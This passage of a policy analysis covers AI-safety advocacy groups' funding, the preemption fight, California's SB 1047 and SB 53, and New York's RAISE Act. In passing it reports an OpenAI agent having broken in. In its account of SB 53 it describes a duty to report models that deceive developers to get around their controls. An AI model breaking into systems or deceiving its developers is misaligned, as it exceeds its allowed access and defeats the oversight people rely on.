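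Trump's allies have made these charges most loudly, but others have made them too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen among a small group of companies and investors that had put more than $180 million into political groups before the midterms. On that view, Anthropic's support for regulation makes no difference, because the company is still paying to shape the rules it must follow. Lasher took the same line on the night he beat Bores, telling the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

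ARI replies that it refuses corporate money and operates independently of its donors. Nothing in its list of backers contradicts the first claim. The rule still allows donations from people who work at AI companies, and one of the four people who gave to ARI's PAC between May 14 and June 3, 2026, was a member of Anthropic's technical staff. That person gave $5,000, the legal maximum for a year, which is too little to matter much.

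Carson's two jobs are a bigger problem for ARI. ARI takes no money from Anthropic, but Carson, its president, also co-founded and helps lead a separate organization that has taken $40 million from the company. That gives him a strong reason not to annoy Anthropic, even if ARI fully follows its funding rule.

The condition on Anthropic's gifts limits election spending less than it seems to. Money for policy work frees other donors' money for elections. Because a 501(c)(4) may not make election work its main activity, $40 million of policy spending also raises the amount Public First Action can lawfully spend on candidates.

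However, Anthropic is not the network's only large backer. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that figure at the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million. Anthropic's July gift would have taken the total past $100 million, so the company's share was no more than about 40%. The other donors to the network's nonprofit arm are not public, and they could have no stake in AI or own a great deal of Anthropic stock.

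The groups' positions are better evidence than their funding of whether they work for Anthropic, but they are also hard to interpret. ARI's framework would subject both Anthropic and its rivals to a verifier. That would be a burden on Anthropic, though under the competition argument the company would accept it. The Hugging Face letter targeted OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, but OpenAI's agent was also the one that had broken in. The most useful cases are disagreements between a group and Anthropic. In July 2024 Anthropic declined to support SB 1047 without amendments that would have weakened it, while the CAIS Action Fund was one of the bill's sponsors. That is hard to explain if the Action Fund was working for Anthropic.

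Hendrycks became an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, a rival of Anthropic, in 2023. He also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which sells safety testing. Critics of SB 1047 pointed out that a law requiring audits could bring the company business. Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan shares in July 2024.

Safety advocates also disagree about whether a favored company would be bad. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute between those who want all developers to stop advancing AI and those who want the most responsible ones to stay ahead. Someone in the second camp could sincerely support a policy that helps Anthropic, with no money involved. The funding record shows who had an opportunity to influence these groups, but not that anybody changed a position because of the money.

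### The fight over preemption

ARI and the Alliance have worked together most on preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the bill without it. Given that margin, no single group can have been decisive. State attorneys general, governors of both parties and children's safety groups had also opposed the moratorium.

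Its supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. The Alliance lobbied on the bill in those months, though the bill also attracted proposals on chip exports. ARI's new lobbyists, the two former Cantwell aides, started in the same period. Cantwell had helped lead the July vote.

In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, which Carson campaigned against. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, because only the Constitution, a federal statute or a rule based on one can override it. The order instead put pressure on states by directing the Justice Department to sue them over their AI laws and agencies to withhold some federal funding from those whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A state that wins in court can keep its law, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost broadband grant may discourage a legislature from passing one.

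By June 2026 preemption was back in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were circulating a draft national framework for AI that included it. ARI and the Alliance organized a letter from more than 200 state lawmakers urging Congress to reject that part. The Hill credited both groups by name, which makes their contribution unusually easy to identify. State lawmakers were the right people to sign because the bill would take away their powers. The CAIS Action Fund's part in the preemption fight is harder to trace.

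By then the argument had shifted from whether to have federal rules to what the states should get in exchange for giving up their own. Public First Action would accept preemption if the federal standard is strong enough. Leading the Future also wants a federal law, but with much lighter duties. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would license private verifiers, falls somewhere between the two positions.

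The midterms strengthened the groups' position. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Hashim thought the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and would have less reason to give up state laws to win Republican support.

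As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed preemption or a general law on frontier AI, and the executive order was still the main federal threat to state laws. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Even if a bill won 60 votes in the Senate, it would need the signature of the president who issued that order, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

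## Encode, the Secure AI Project and the California bills SB 1047 and SB 53

California went further than Congress in September 2025, when it enacted SB 53, the country's first law on how developers of frontier models manage catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, exactly a year earlier. Encode sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53.

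Sneha Revanur founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020, when she was 15. California was about to vote on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with computerized risk assessments, and the group began by campaigning against such uses of algorithms. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur said she had at first worried that society would hand decisions to AI systems that weren't good enough. After ChatGPT came out in her first year of college, she worried more that society was underestimating what AI could do.

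Encode also changed its methods. It used to depend on unpaid high school and college students, who could produce many calls to Congress but, in Revanur's view, got too few results. It now has a small professional staff and works through organizations that already have a position on an issue, such as children's safety groups.

Encode's co-executive directors, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, have worked on some of the same issues, and Encode has not published how they divide their duties. According to its staff page, Gandhi led the group's work against federal preemption and on a law restricting AI in nuclear weapons systems, while Billen worked on both issues and on AI companions, state bills and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel and vice president of state affairs, is responsible for state policy and once worked at the CAIS Action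 Fund. Seve Christian, who runs the California work, was the lead legislative staffer on SB 53 before joining Encode.

Nick Beckstead and Thomas Woodside, the founders of the Secure AI Project, had also worked at the Center for AI Safety. Beckstead was its policy lead, according to *About Me*. Before that he managed grants at Open Philanthropy and ran the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until FTX collapsed in 2022. Woodside had also worked at a Georgetown University think tank on technology and security.

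Secondary accounts disagree about when the Secure AI Project was founded, but its 2024 tax return suggests late 2024, after the veto of SB 1047. According to the return, as republished by the website Civic Intelligence, the group had no assets at the start of 2024, received $195,025 in gifts during the year and spent nothing. The return lists Beckstead as a full-time CEO with no pay. A group with a full-time leader and no expenses had probably only just started. The return also confirms that the group is a 501(c)(4).

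### Grants to the two groups

Jaan Tallinn is the best-documented donor to both Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $516,000 for Encode and $772,000 for the CAIS Action Fund. The fund had already awarded the Secure AI Project an early grant of $520,000, which under the fund's rules replaced the evaluators' smaller recommendation of $383,000.

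That makes about $1.8 million for three lobbying groups, more than the Center for AI Policy needed for a year. The list shows that a major AI safety funder was still funding lobbying in 2025. It doesn't show that Tallinn preferred these three groups to the center, which had run out of money by then.

Three evaluators on what the fund calls its Freedom Track accounted for most of the money recommended for each group, with $504,000 of Encode's total and $331,000 of the Secure AI Project's $383,000. Different evaluators might have recommended very little for either group.

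The size of the Future of Life Institute's funding for Encode is unconfirmed, as are the Secure AI Project's other donors.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action, which usually campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, roughly five times the estimate for GPT-4.

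The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, also sets out what SB 1047 would have required:

1. Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely.
2. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
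3. An outside auditor had to check whether the developer was complying.

A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train such a model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

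The liability rules drew the most attention. If a developer's violation led to death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offense. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. In August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments that softened the standard to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence cases, and removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state.

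Opponents argued that the bill would end the release of open models, which anyone can download and change. A developer cannot shut down a copy on somebody else's computer or know how that person will use it. The sponsors answered that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model would become responsible for it. This answer addressed the shutdown problem better than the liability problem, because a modification costing less than that could still make an open model harmful, and the original developer might then have to prove in court that it had taken reasonable care.

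Startups also complained about the burden. The sponsors pointed to the $100 million threshold, which no ordinary startup would reach. But many startups build on open models from large companies such as Meta and would suffer if those companies stopped releasing them.

Other critics wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Supporters replied that the developer is the only party able to test a model before thousands of businesses adopt it. OpenAI argued that the safety of frontier models was a matter for Congress.

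Encode helped recruit labor unions and Hollywood actors to support SB 1047, and Elon Musk endorsed it. Anthropic, which had refused to support the original text, wrote after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models for regulation only by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. But he rejected the view that California should leave the matter to Washington, and agreed that the state could not wait for a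 catastrophe before acting.

### SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with a much smaller bill. The Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as a sponsor, but the campaign kept much of the Center for AI Safety's experience because Beckstead, Woodside and Calvin were involved. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the March version, which contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. No opponent wrote to the committee in time for its April hearing. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, but the vote is weak evidence of support for the final law because most of the law's duties were added later.

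In July Wiener added rules on transparency and incident reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed requiring yearly outside audits from 2030. It also proposed exempting companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

The amendments of September 5 reversed much of this. They removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors, including the outside testers who might be the first to find a dangerous flaw, lost their whistleblower protection. The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature. One change broadened the bill, which had defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more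 than $1 billion in damage. The new text lowered the number of people to 50.

Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 |
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of over $100 million | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
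| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |
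| Supervision | New state board | Existing state offices |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its models from theft. Each time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. Smaller companies that reach the computing threshold must publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses. Both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

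SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. This gives cautious companies some protection against rivals that promise a lot and do little, but it also gives every company a reason to promise less. Embarrassment is the main restraint on weakening a framework, since a developer can do so as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

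A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties. The law also creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, as Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 release. If a model causes a disaster and its developer has followed its own framework, the victims must rely on ordinary law.

SB 53 does cover some risks that a company could otherwise keep to itself. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody has been hurt. This applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use only internally.

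Revanur told 80,000 Hours that internal use stayed in the bill mainly because the sponsors fought for it. The drafts support part of that account. The July text required companies to publish their assessments of internal use, while the final text requires only confidential summaries, normally sent to the Office of Emergency Services every three months. Business groups were still objecting to that schedule in September. The drafts can't show whether Encode, another sponsor or Wiener kept the requirement in the bill.

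### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The legislature passed both bills, so the main change was in the governor's position. His published reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain that change. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, which leaves out even more of the small developers he had worried about. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this point in September 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model.

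The expert report gave Newsom a reason to sign SB 53, because a veto would have meant rejecting the advice of experts he had chosen. After vetoing SB 1047, he had set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it hard to dismiss the group as a front for the bill's supporters. In its June 2025 report, the group favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based the July amendments to SB 53 on those ideas.

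The final bill followed the report only in part. The September amendments removed independent evaluation, which the experts had stressed, and raised the thresholds based on company size, which the experts had warned against using. The report probably mattered more for the political cover it provided than for its influence on the bill's text.

Industry opposition was also weaker. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the chamber and its allies said they would drop their opposition if Wiener made further changes, including a 60-day period to correct violations and more flexible deadlines for incident reports. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed the bill outright. OpenAI took no formal position on the final version, though Revanur says the company was privately lobbying against the bill.

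The narrower duties caused much of this softening, so it is not a separate explanation. Encode (2025) presented the July version as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Anthropic likewise wrote in its letter of support that the bill would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did. A company has little reason to spend money fighting a duty it already meets. The letter also fits the criticism that safety laws cost Anthropic less than they cost its rivals, although OpenAI and Google were publishing similar frameworks.

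Revanur accepts that opinion in Sacramento had shifted by 2025, partly because of new reasoning models, and that SB 53 wasn't a victory against the odds. She argues that the SB 1047 campaign made SB 53 possible by building a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office. This is plausible, since without SB 1047 there would have been no veto and probably no working group. It is weaker evidence that Encode itself was important, because Wiener and Economic Security California Action were also involved in both campaigns.

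SB 53's narrower duties are the best single explanation for why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. The bill left out the provisions that he and the companies had most reason to resist, and the expert report he had commissioned let him present it as a new approach.

### OpenAI's subpoena

During the last weeks of negotiation over SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home while he was having dinner with his wife. The subpoena was part of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Encode was not a party to the suit but had filed a brief opposing the plan. OpenAI also served Encode at its corporate address.

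Calvin made the episode public in October 2025, in a thread that drew about 6 million views. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53 and was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Revanur later said Encode had feared its conversations with legislators would leak. She also considered it unusual to serve a general counsel personally.

OpenAI called the subpoena routine litigation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied publicly that Encode had entered the case on Musk's side, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk, a competitor, was behind it. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

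OpenAI had a fair reason to ask who had paid for a brief in its own case, but that reason doesn't easily justify asking for messages about a state bill that OpenAI had an interest in weakening. The timing made the request look worse, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to disrupt the bill, because Musk's lawsuit had also reached a busy stage that summer.

Encode soon softened its tone. In a statement, it called OpenAI's worries about collusion reasonable and said the company wanted to be a force for good. The 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested this looked like appeasement. Revanur answered that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. By mid-2026, OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that included outside audits. Revanur attributed the change partly to outside pressure and partly to OpenAI's employees, and did not give Encode sole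 credit.

### After SB 53

New York's legislature passed its own frontier-model bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, which gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline.

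Encode's part in New York's RAISE Act is harder to judge than its part in the California bills, because outside groups seldom have as formal a role in other states as they do in California. Encode credits Billen with helping to advance the bill, and Revanur says California's example made the work there easier. The Secure AI Project's role in the RAISE Act is unconfirmed.

A weak first law can also limit how strict other states' laws become. New York, for example, lowered its penalties toward California's. Illinois better supports Revanur's view that standards can keep rising, since its legislature passed the outside audit requirement that California had dropped.

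The Secure AI Project also wants more than SB 53. In 2026 it endorsed Tom Steyer, a Democrat, for governor of California. In a statement published by Steyer's campaign, Beckstead called him the only candidate with an explicit AI policy plan. He praised Steyer's commitments to mandatory safety testing before release, minimum safety standards and a sovereign wealth fund to share AI's economic benefits. SB 53 contains none of these, and the testing and minimum standards would bring back the kind of direct duty that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

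Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Wiener is leaving the state senate for Congress, so the sponsors of any stronger bill will need a new author and the next governor's signature. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents developers have disclosed, without naming the companies. Revanur has said the state offices enforcing the law may lack the expertise and information security for the job.
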